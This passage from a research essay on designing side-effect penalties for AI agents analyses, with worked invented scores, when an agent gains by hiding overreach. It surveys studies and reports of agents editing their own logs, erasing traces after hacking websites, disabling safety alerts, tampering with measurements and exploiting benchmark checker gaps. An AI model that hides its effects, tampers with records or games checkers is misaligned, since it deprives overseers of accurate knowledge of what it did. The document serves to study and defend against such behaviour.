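3. Hiding therefore never raises the score. The agent can reduce its losses only by changing less, and training favours runs that do.

In the earlier example, restraint earned 8 points, open overreach 10 and quiet overreach 9.5, and both kinds of overreach did harm of 5. When the penalty depended on what the grader noticed, quiet overreach scored highest at a weight of 1. If a record contains all of the harm, restraint scores 8, open overreach 5 and quiet overreach 4.5. Quiet overreach now scores lowest because the detour still loses the agent half a point but no longer reduces the penalty.

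The argument shows only that concealment doesn't raise the agent's score. At a weight of 0.2, restraint scores 8, open overreach 9 and quiet overreach 8.5, so the agent would overreach every time but have no reason to hide it. Restraint scores highest at any weight above 0.4, whereas the weight had to exceed 3 when the grader noticed quiet overreach 10% of the time.

All of this assumes that the record covers the agent's effects, that the agent can't alter it or gain by erasing traces, and that a fixed rule decides which changes count. It also assumes that other people's reactions don't add to the penalty and that the agent can't get the task reward by misleading a grader.

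### Effects outside the record

Suppose the record still holds all of the harm from open overreach but only a share c of the harm from quiet overreach. At a weight of 1, quiet overreach then scores 9.5 − 5c.

| Share of the quiet harm in the record | Score for quiet overreach | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | Restraint |
| 90% | 5 | Restraint |
| 50% | 7 | Restraint |
| 30% | 8 | Restraint and quiet overreach tie |
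| 10% | 9 | Quiet overreach |

Restraint gives the agent the highest reward only if c, the share of the harm that the record captures, exceeds 0.3. Hidden overreach earns more than open overreach when c is below 0.9. So if a task has no permitted solution and restraint earns nothing, the agent gains by hiding its overreach once the record misses more than a tenth of the harm.

At other weights, restraint scores higher if c, the share of the harm that the record covers, exceeds 0.3/w. The same threshold applies to p, a grader's chance of noticing the harm. A record that covers 10% of the harm is no better on average than a grader who notices it 10% of the time. But coverage is easier to measure and improve, because developers can make known changes and check whether they appear in the record.

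Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a limit that applies to any record. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. If the records could be identical whether or not the claim is true, no rule that reads only those records can safely confirm or reject it. A footprint penalty has the same limitation because it deducts the same amount from any two runs with the same record, however different their real effects were.

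In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, and the log's digital signatures are valid. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The gateway's list doesn't show who sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account.

An auditor can call the claim undecidable when there is such a gap, but a reward has to be a number. If the reward ignores unrecorded effects, the agent gains by moving its effects to places without a record, for example by having an outside service do the work. If it penalises every gap, the agent also loses points when a server happens to lose its logs. One compromise is a fixed penalty for leaving the recorded systems, provided the record shows the agent leaving. In the invented example with 10% coverage, a penalty of more than 1 point would make restraint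 the best option again.

The best remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed or invented entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. Cryptographic protection of that log exposed none of the 28 alterations, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. An outside log works this well only if the agent can't bypass it. Developers can make this harder by restricting the agent to systems they record, but the restriction also limits the work it can do.

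### A record within the agent's reach

Complete recording is of little use if the agent can edit the record. Suppose editing takes k points off the agent's score but removes the whole penalty. Open overreach then scores 10 − k however heavily the penalty is weighted, so it scores higher than restraint whenever k is below 2.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can tamper with either the program that computes the reward or the information that the program receives. In their example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, so the program counts diamonds that aren't there. An agent under a footprint penalty might similarly alter the program's list of allowed changes or the snapshot taken before the run.

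An agent has a reason to tamper only if it can and if doing so raises its reward. Developers can therefore remove the reason by ensuring that the agent's actions affect the record only through the changes the record is meant to contain. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent sharing its camera with the reward program may need a clear view to do its task, which could naturally deter it from tampering with the camera. An office agent doesn't need the snapshots used to penalise it, so falsifying them wouldn't interfere with its work. Naiff and Goel note a similar risk in designs where the agent estimates its own impact, because those designs assume that it won't tamper with its model of the world.

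Adding more measurements helps only partly if the agent can reach them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which several measurements all wrongly indicate a good outcome. One of its datasets contains short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. Three checks test the hardness of the vault's contents, their shine, and whether a printed list of them includes a diamond. In one program the diamond is gone, but an equally hard rock passes the hardness check and altered code makes the other two checks pass.

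Roger and colleagues trained models to distinguish such cases from real successes without giving them the true answers for the difficult examples. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. They created the tampering examples themselves, so the results don't show how well detection would work against a model that had learned to tamper.

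Current agents do alter records they can reach. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Completing the task earned at most 0.8 points out of 1, and a higher score required a shorter log of the run. The agents saw only their scores, not this rule. All ten combinations tampered with their logs at least once on each of two tasks. A score that rises as the log gets shorter is in effect a footprint penalty computed from a record the agent can edit, so the experiment is close to a direct test of such a penalty. Because the reward was designed to favour tampering, the results are weak evidence of how often agents would tamper in ordinary work.

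The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking tests had a similar motive, since they expected a grader to audit their transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. Some realised that a grader would probably not rely on the logs they could edit directly. But some also managed to falsify the results of their commands before these reached the transcript, and a secure copy of the transcript would only preserve the false results. OpenAI has also disclosed that an agent switched off automatic alerts in one case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

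Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence and still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Rein nevertheless recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted and protecting the recording systems as critical security infrastructure. For a footprint penalty, this would mean taking snapshots from outside the environment with credentials the agent never holds, and computing the penalty on a separate machine.

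### Traces the agent erases

Logs are often part of the environment they record, so log entries count as changes too. Suppose an agent opens a confidential file it doesn't need, and the system adds a line to its access log. If the penalty compares only the first and last states of the environment, the agent loses, say, 0.3 points for the new line. If the agent deletes the line, the two states match and it loses nothing, so the penalty rewards it for destroying evidence.

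Ignoring the access log altogether would remove this reward, but the agent could then delete entries without penalty. It is better to let the system add entries and to penalise the agent for deleting or editing any. This requires a record of every write rather than two snapshots. Developers would still have to penalise the agent separately for opening the file.

Everitt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, then some reward based on that history avoids rewarding false information. Their proof rewards only that way of acting, which is impractical because developers could program it directly. But it shows the advantage of a full history, which still contains tampering that is no longer visible in the final state. A full history can't protect the reward program, because once an agent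 has replaced the program, the original can no longer deduct points.

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Developers often store in each entry a *hash* of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that previous entry's contents. If someone later edits an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) says such logs are meant to make later changes, deletions and gaps detectable. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which checking a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident and protect them.

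Someone who controls the whole log can still rebuild its hash chain from the beginning, so another party has to keep a copy of a recent hash. The chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* raises the question of whether a log stays complete and fast under a real workload.

If developers penalise the agent less for changes that it reverses, so that it still restores files it deleted by mistake, they should not extend the lower penalty to removing log entries.

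It isn't always clear whether an agent is hiding something or just tidying up. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), OpenAI agents that hacked Australian government websites tried to erase traces of their activity. The security firm Asymmetric Security couldn't determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. If erasing traces raised the score, training would reinforce it whether or not the agent meant to hide anything.

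### Deciding which changes were excessive

A complete list of changes still has to be divided into allowed and stray ones. If a program does this using a rule fixed before the run, two runs with the same changes get the same penalty. If a grader decides afterwards, the penalty also depends on how the changes look. Let q be the probability that the grader judges a harmful change on the list to be excessive. The expected penalty is then

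w · q · h

This has the same form as the noticed-action penalty. An agent can lower q by giving a file an innocent name, adding a plausible explanation, or burying the change among hundreds of harmless ones. Quiet overreach again scores 9 at a weight of 1 if its q is 10%, even though the record is complete.

In an exchange on *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's page on the online reference site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that an agent could learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. Even an agent that knew only whether a change was big could assume that a certain share of big changes were important.

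Yudkowsky replies that people can check only a limited number of changes. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can examine 440 changes, so they would miss a catastrophic change that ranks 1,000th on their list. Christiano also recognises that a smarter agent's plans may be partly optimised to appear low-impact.

Developers can avoid much of this by having graders choose the allowed changes before the run and having a program apply their decisions. If an unexpected kind of change turns up, a grader can rule on it without seeing the agent's explanation, and the program can apply the ruling to every run. The agent then can't benefit in a single run from presenting its changes well. A poorly written list of allowed changes will still penalise useful work, and developers have to keep the agent from influencing the list. Yudkowsky warns that an agent planning across several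 tasks may have a reason to get its programmers to exempt more consequences.

### Penalties that reward silence

People react to changes they notice, so a penalty that counts their reactions gives the agent a reason to keep them from noticing. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has to paint all cars pink while affecting as little else as possible. If people's responses to their pink cars count as part of the AI's impact, it could reduce the penalty by obscuring their vision. A more capable AI might edit their brains so that they didn't notice the change.

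Suppose the agent makes d changes directly, and people who notice them make r more. If n is the probability that people notice, then

expected footprint = d + n · r

A penalty on this footprint depends once again on the chance of notice.

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and tells its owner, who restores it and emails three colleagues about the mistake. The final state contains four new messages, one from the agent and three from the owner, so at 0.3 points per change the agent loses 1.2 points. If the agent says nothing, the file stays missing and the agent loses only 0.3. Training would favour silence, even though telling the owner got the file restored.

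Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider defining low impact as being undetectable. They suggest that if no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person very likely had a low impact. Let X mean that the AI is turned on, let b be some background information, and let g be a likely future. The AI has a low impact if

P(g | X, b) = P(g | ¬X, b)

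Under this definition, each future is estimated to be equally likely whether or not the AI is turned on. If an ordinary observer made these estimates, the AI could satisfy the definition by destroying the evidence of what it had done. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use the estimates of an idealised agent with unlimited reasoning power, which would be much harder to deceive. They acknowledge that such an agent might always detect the AI, however little it did.

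Even with an ideal observer, a penalty based on this definition could still count against an agent for warning people about a mistake. If they respond to the warning, the future differs more from one in which the AI was never turned on than if the agent had stayed silent, and the observer can detect that difference.

Developers can instead penalise only the agent's own writes and exempt messages that report a problem. In the office example, the agent then loses 0.3 for deleting the file whether or not it tells the owner. If developers also reduce the penalty for mistakes that the agent reports, the agent does better by reporting them. As long as some penalty remains, the agent gains nothing by making mistakes in order to report them.

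These exemptions can create new loopholes. For example, an agent could persuade a colleague to delete a folder instead of writing to the folder itself. Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would be even riskier. In Yudkowsky's example, it would permit pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. A narrower rule could exempt messages sent through one reporting channel, while still counting anything the agent asks other people to do.

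Yudkowsky also suggests using an impact measure to alert operators to a plan's effects in order of size, which would make disclosure the measure's main purpose. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* describes a more direct approach, training an agent to produce a visible signal when it misbehaves.

### A task reward that still depends on appearances

Even with a perfect footprint penalty, an agent can still gain task reward by misleading the grader. Faking the work also tends to leave a smaller footprint than doing it. In another invented example, an agent can research a report properly for 8 points, with unavoidable stray changes that incur a 0.5-point penalty. Or it can make up a report that fools the grader 95% of the time, earning 7.6 points on average with no stray changes. Honest research earns more without the footprint penalty, but the penalty lowers its score to 7.5, below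 the made-up report's 7.6.

Lang and colleagues show that an agent can have an incentive to mislead evaluators even about things outside its control. In one of their mathematical examples, the policy hides bad luck and gives something up to reveal good luck. Similarly, an agent that failed because a server was down could have a reason to hide the failure, even though it had changed nothing it shouldn't have.

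If success is visible in the environment state, developers can compute the task reward from the same record they use for the penalty. An agent that claimed to have booked a flight would then get no reward unless a reservation existed. This doesn't work for the quality of a report or the soundness of advice, which a person or model still has to judge.

### What a policy learns where records are missing

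A trained agent may later work in places where its changes aren't recorded. It could have learned to change less everywhere, or to change less only where its changes are recorded. Both policies would have earned the same reward if every place the agent used in training had a record, but the selective policy would have earned more if some places had no record and overreach there helped with the task.

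Feedback from evaluators has the same gap, because they can't distinguish outcomes that look identical to them. In the software example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit the feedback just as well as the correct one does.

A footprint penalty gives an agent no direct information about changes outside the record. Its behaviour there depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises. An agent that has learned not to comment on tickets unnecessarily might also leave calendars alone, because the two situations are similar. But it might instead learn which systems it is penalised for changing.

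METR's investigation offers slight evidence for selective learning. Agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. METR also says they may have got the idea from a paper about the hacking test or from general knowledge of how such graders work.

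An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Developers could train a model with a penalty that covers email and tickets but not calendars. They would then test it on all three, using a hidden record that covers everything, and compare its calendar changes with those it made before training.

| Stray calendar changes after training | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fall about as much as those in email and tickets | The model changes less in general |
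| Stay about the same | The restraint is limited to email and tickets |
| Rise | The model has moved its effects outside the record |

If calendar changes stayed the same, the model might still not have learned to detect recording, because it could have learned better habits only with email and tickets. A second test would use the same tools throughout and vary only whether signs of recording appeared in the model's input. If the model made more stray changes when those signs were absent, it would be responding to the recording itself.

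Developers could also make selective restraint harder to learn by randomly varying which systems they record during training. If they recorded each system in half of the runs, doubling the penalty's weight would keep the average penalty the same, and stray changes would not reliably go unpenalised in any system. Experiments by Wong and colleagues give some reason to expect this to help, since their models couldn't learn to exploit monitors that made random mistakes. Developers would still have to ensure that nothing in the environment, such as a slower response or an extra process, revealed which systems they were recording.

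## What records that look complete have missed

Developers can find gaps in a record by making a known change and seeing whether the checking program reports it, but they can easily neglect to do this. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, points out that every test run uses the checker without testing it, so its faults go unreported.

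### Correct runs with one extra change

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the checkers of two benchmarks in this way. In AppWorld, agents use program calls to operate simulated everyday apps, such as the payment service Venmo. WorkArena sets browser tasks in ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle IT problems and equipment. Researchers also use both checkers' verdicts as training rewards.

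Abrich started from each benchmark's own correct solution and edited it by hand in one place. Some edits left out part of the work or changed a requested value. Others kept all the requested work and added one unrequested change. A separate program checked the stored data for the extra change before the benchmark's checker graded an AppWorld run with a repeated action or a WorkArena run with an extra field. This check matters because repeating an action often does nothing. For example, liking a song a second time added no record.

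| Edit | AppWorld runs graded | Passed despite a confirmed error | WorkArena runs graded | Passed despite a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| One unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The checkers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work. In the other nine, the omitted field already had the right value by default, so the result was correct. Both checkers did well at confirming the requested change but much worse at confirming that nothing else had changed (the frame condition). Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the choice of edits partly explains this contrast.

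In AppWorld, the extra change was always a repeat of the last write. The 48 tasks come from 16 templates with three variants each. The repeat added no counted write in 11 templates. It did in the other five, and the tests rejected it in three of those but accepted it in every variant of the remaining two.

One of those two templates asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. The edited run sends the last one twice, which creates a fourth request and an extra notification. The tests check which tables changed, whether older requests are intact, and whether each new request has the right amount for its receiver. The amount check keeps one entry per receiver, so two requests to the same person become one entry. The other template adds songs to a queue, and its tests compare sets of songs, which also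 drop duplicates. The SABENCH formula misses a second reply to the same message for the same reason.

The repair added one test per template to count the new requests or songs. The patched tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. Abrich also tried them on 17 older agent runs, and they passed the same 13 that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, however, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, which counting songs can't catch. Abrich suggests a single comparison of the whole final state with the expected one, as Agent-Diff does.

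### A warning that disappears with the page

WorkArena has a defence against extra changes. Its checker compares only the requested fields of a submitted form, but a script in the web page monitors the other fields. If the agent changes one of them, the script sets a flag, and the checker gives no reward if it finds the flag. The weakness is that the flag exists only in that page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new one.

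When Abrich ran the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled an extra field, such as an incident's category. These runs covered 12 fields on two kinds of form. The other 48 of the 84 scheduled comparisons gave no usable result, mostly because each test object received a new serial number.

BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, normally calls the checker after every step, so if an agent fills in a field and submits the form in separate steps, the checker runs between them. Abrich repeated the test under these conditions with the same 12 fields.

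| Kind of extra field | Agent fills it first | Agent fills it last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down menu (4 fields) | No reward | No reward |
| Text, or a link to another record (8 fields) | No reward | Full reward |

The likely reason is that the browser reports a drop-down choice immediately but reports new text only when the user leaves the field. If the agent fills a text field last, it leaves that field by clicking the submit button. The script can set its flag only then, and the new page normally erases the flag before the checker runs. Abrich's repaired copy keeps the flag in the browser's storage, outside the page. It rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

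### Full reward for a duplicate payment request

Three published training methods would give the run with the duplicate payment request the same maximum reward as the correct run. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 when every test passes, Entropy-Preserving RL uses the fraction of tests passed, and ProCredit adds a bonus for progress on tests that failed at the start. All three rewards depend only on the test results, and both runs pass all four tests. Each paper reports training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes all three payment tasks.

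The duplicate doesn't change such a reward. Training on it wouldn't teach an agent to send duplicates, but it also wouldn't correct an agent that had picked up the habit, for example by retrying after a slow response. The duplicate also wouldn't stand out in an audit for suspiciously high scores, because the run gets the same score as a correct one.

Agents sometimes repeat this call even when nobody has edited their runs. AppWorld's published results from 2024 contain 249 runs that created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent made the same call twice, and six of those ended with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request, so no run with a repeated call passed when it should have failed. But these runs come from other tasks and older models, and they give no rate for the tasks with the gap.

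Abrich trained no model, so it is still unknown whether training would make the duplicates more common. To find out, Abrich proposes training one model on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting duplicates in both. The audit covers 8 of the 30 templates in the training set, and the only stray change Abrich tested in AppWorld was a repeated call, so the counts show that gaps exist but not how many there are.

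According to Abrich, Sun (August 2026) found a similar pattern by altering valid final states, rather than runs, in three benchmarks, τ²-Bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, and running the official checkers on them. The checkers rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits. The ten they missed were all collateral changes, meaning changes outside the task, in ToolSandbox. Sun's AppWorld sample contained no edits of that kind, so the checker's good result there doesn't conflict with the duplicates.

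### Tools that misreport what they did

Even a strict comparison of states depends on the tools changing the data as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked this for 34 tools in four benchmarks. They turned each tool's description into precise conditions, ran most of the tools from a known state, and compared the result with the description. They confirmed that seven tools were faulty and that one grader relies on a tool's own report of what it did.

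The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records. When an agent places an order, the tool returns a success message, but no record changes. This simplification is documented, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader accepts the success message as evidence and doesn't check the resulting record in any of the 150 tasks that require an action. Because no record changes, a footprint penalty would be zero no matter what the agent ordered or for which patient.

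A faulty tool can also corrupt the list of allowed changes. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, cancelling a reservation never releases the seats. The checker compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution produces, but the agent and the reference solution use the same tool, so both databases contain the same error. Any method that derives its target from a reference run, as *StateForge* does, inherits faults like this one.

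In the telephone tasks of τ²-bench, someone had disabled the rule that only an active line can receive more data. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which the agent suspended a line, added data to it and reactivated it. The checker gave all of them full reward, but rejected all of them once the team repaired the tool to enforce the rule, because the required data was never added. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the test shows that the checker can reward this violation but not how often it does.

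In AgentDojo, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behave differently from their descriptions. One cancels a calendar event but leaves it in the calendar's listings. The true number may be higher, because the audit's program caught only 11 of the 44 planted faults it could score in real tools. Its trial calls never triggered most of the faults it missed.

Checking can disturb the record. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes a checker that replays a reference solution on a live database. The checker can return the right answer and still leave the database in the wrong state for the next program.

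### State that the snapshot leaves out

Snapshots usually cover the data that applications store, but other state also affects what happens next. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, compares only the public properties of its simulated services. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *CAREFUL-Bench* that the current folder of the leaderboard's simulated file system is private, so the comparison misses it. If an agent leaves the system in the wrong folder, the check passes unless a later command exposes the mistake.

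Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a less obvious case by replaying old AppWorld runs. Two replays of one run matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same program in both. It logged out and tried to add a playlist using a login token from earlier in the run, which worked in one replay but was refused in the other. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, not in the database, and only one replay had cancelled the token the program used. An agent could therefore lock another program out of an account without changing the database.

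A wider snapshot can fix both gaps by including private properties and the memory of running services. Developers need a log to catch calls that leave no lasting difference. When Kovalenko and Redchych replayed logged runs call by call, the leading model lost 14.5 points for destructive calls that the task didn't require and the official check hadn't penalised. A program could identify which of the 128 functions write data by running each one and comparing states. Two people and two language models judged which of the 49 that do were destructive, and all four agreed on only 38. They disagreed, for instance, over whether filing a support ticket counts as reaching other people.

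### Information the agent reads or passes on

Some effects barely show up in stored state, however carefully developers take the snapshots. Reading data is the simplest example. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, describe an agent that needs one of a patient's vital signs and also retrieves the patient's national identity number and home address, which changes nothing in the health record.

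Ten models were tested on 1,182 such tasks, each of which the agent could complete without the extra information. The small Llama 3.2 3B retrieved something unnecessary least often, in 6.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so most often, in 52.0%. Models that completed more tasks also tended to retrieve more unnecessary information. Newer versions have replaced most of these models, so the rates are dated.

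Zhang and colleagues do catch this behaviour with a wider record. They log what every tool returns, and a program searches the log for items on a list. But the list has to be made in advance, and they had to decide what the agent needed for each task. Making such a list is harder when the sensitive fact has to be inferred. In one group of cases, the agent retrieves a customer's purchases, which together suggest that she is pregnant, although no field records this.

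Passing information on leaves a trace, but the trace often looks innocent, because an authorised email counts as one allowed change whatever it contains. *GapLeak* (2026), a test of web agents, searches the agent's final submission for the names, addresses and phone numbers of people other than the subject of the task. This works for details known in advance. *AgentCIScope* (2026) instead gives a language model a privacy contract for each task that defines what is private and where it must not go. The model then identifies the steps where the agent leaked something. The record should therefore include the contents of messages, but someone has to judge whether the recipient should have had them.

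Reading can also remove options. Zhang (2026) studied this in *Seen Is Set in Stone* with 60 short puzzles about time travel. In one, a dance can take place only if a golden dragon head was on a van on Saturday. The agent may go back and load the head, but anything it has already read stays true. If the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left, and the photo shows the head still in the hall, the agent can no longer load it. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The table covers the 30 puzzles that contain a record best left unread.

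| Model | Read the harmful record | Read it when notes said what each record would fix | Success without the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 81% | 45% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Most of these models understood the rule. After reading a harmful record, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change it had ruled out. They had not considered the rule before looking. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, a general reminder attached to every record worked about as well as notes naming what each record would fix.

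The time travel case is artificial, but Zhang gives two everyday parallels. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up their only sample. A wider record would include both, since the receipt is an outgoing message and the sample is a used resource, but neither entry would show how much the agent had given up. A reachability penalty could measure that if its model of the environment treats reading as an action with consequences.

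### What people come to believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes side effects on what people know or believe. An agent can create a false belief by telling somebody something untrue, or by changing the world without their knowledge. It can leave people ignorant by moving things to places they don't know about. Even a true belief can do harm. In the paper's example, Bob stays at home because he thinks the mall is closed. His assistant tells him it is open, so he goes and catches an infection.

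One remedy, tested in a simulated kitchen, gives a robot extra reward according to how well a person is likely to do afterwards, given what the person can observe. The robot cooks a meal, and then a person comes in who didn't watch it and can't see into closed cupboards. Without the extra reward, the robot put all the utensils and dishes in the nearest cupboard. In one version of the test, the person looked only where the dishes used to be and never finished the task. In another, the robot knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped. With the extra reward, the robot put everything back and walked around the sign.

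The researchers also tried a robot that assumed the person could see everything. It still knocked over the sign, because someone who could see that the floor was wet wouldn't need one. The method's benefit therefore comes from modelling what the person can observe. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, which would be much harder to do for an office full of people.

A snapshot of the kitchen would list the moved dishes and the fallen sign as displaced objects, without marking the sign as dangerous. A misleading sentence in an authorised report wouldn't count as a stray change. A wider record can include everything the agent showed or told people, but not what they concluded from it. Someone has to judge whether the agent's words or actions were likely to mislead, or ask the people affected.

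### Harmless steps that add up

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what came before it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing agent that sends a campaign draft to an outside platform, which is routine unless the draft picked up internal pricing information at an earlier step. The researchers built 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but it breaks company policy in only one of them.

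A language model that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and reconstructed the relevant facts, such as approvals and the sources of the content, it caught 96% but wrongly flagged about 6% of the compliant workflows. Access to the earlier steps wasn't enough, since a rule-based filter that read them without reconstructing those facts left 92% of the violations in place.

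The same team examined four weeks of a real retailer's marketing workflows. Only 8% had ended in a policy violation, but 61% of the workflows it classed as risky were about to take a final step that would have broken policy. Many drafts contained restricted information but hadn't yet been sent. A comparison of states would list each as an ordinary new draft. A wider record helps if it tracks where information came from and who approved its use. A program can then apply any precisely written policy, but vaguer policies need a judge.

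Other effects arrive after the run ends. In a case from *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for safety testing, an agent reuses a group identifier from an earlier support request to delete a membership without asking. The deletion also queues a job that will take 14 active tickets away from whoever is handling them. A snapshot taken immediately would show one deleted membership and one waiting job, with all 14 tickets still assigned. A second snapshot after the job has run would show the full effect. But the longer developers wait, the more changes by other people they have to separate from the agent's.

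Effects in outside systems are harder to follow. One AgentDojo tool adds a person to a Slack workspace and, according to its description, emails them an invitation. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the simulation has nowhere to store such an email, so they couldn't trace which scores the missing email affects. A real company could log the email as it left, but it couldn't take a snapshot of the recipient's mailbox or record what the recipient did next. Someone would have to estimate those consequences or set a fixed penalty for every outgoing message.

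### Harm from what the agent leaves undone

A footprint penalty applies to what an agent does, so it rarely penalises the agent for not doing something it should have done. The task reward covers an omission only if the task mentions what was left out. Abrich's planted omissions failed because every one that mattered left out something the user had requested.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can notice only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. No instruction mentions the danger. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to order noodles with peanut sauce for a lunch meeting, and a calendar note lists one guest's peanut allergy. The agent places the order without mentioning the allergy. The state difference contains only the change that the user allowed, so the agent gets no penalty and the full task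 reward.

A program can detect some omissions. If a rule requires the user's approval before a deletion or payment, the conversation log shows whether the agent asked. Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who answers such questions to the Berkeley tests. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with approval for every such action. The original tests had discouraged asking, because their user never replied and an agent that waited for a reply failed the turn.

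The peanut order is different because no rule required the agent to ask. Developers could add checks for allergies and every other hazard they foresee. For hazards they don't foresee, a grader has to judge whether a careful assistant would have noticed the danger and spoken up. A fuller record can help by showing that the agent had opened the calendar note before it placed the order.

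## Models trained to leave other people's work unchanged

A gap in a checker matters more when the checker's verdict is used as a training reward, because training then improves only what the checker covers. OpenAI's Codex models edit the files of a software project, often while the user is editing them too. Since at least November 2025, OpenAI has based part of the models' reward on whether the user's edits survive.

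### A simulated user who edits the same files

A coding agent asked to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may run a command that permanently erases changes nobody has saved to the project's history. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits. It rewarded the agent for not reverting them, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the same training in the same words, so OpenAI was already using the method in November 2025.

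This reward depends on whether the simulated user's edits are still in the files, whatever the agent writes about them. The developers know which edits the simulated user made, so a program could check for them, though OpenAI hasn't described its check in that much detail. An agent that reverted an edit and didn't mention it in its closing message would lose the same reward as one that admitted it.

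OpenAI hasn't published the formula either. A simple version would be

reward = T(τ) + β · S(τ)

where S(τ) is 1 if all the simulated user's edits survive the run and 0 if the agent reverts any of them. Paying a bonus of β for survival works like deducting β for a loss, because training compares attempts with one another.

Unlike a penalty on the full state difference, S(τ) covers only the simulated user's edits. If the agent deletes a file that the simulated user never touched, stops somebody's running process or empties a database, S(τ) is still 1. This part of the reward doesn't cover most of what a coding agent could damage in real use.

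### Scores on the destructive-actions test

OpenAI built a test of whether the training worked, which measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1. The scores of the first four models in the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and those of the next three come from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last two columns come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which uses a changed version of the test.

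| Model | Avoidance, earlier test | Avoidance, July 2026 test | Avoidance and a correct result, July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
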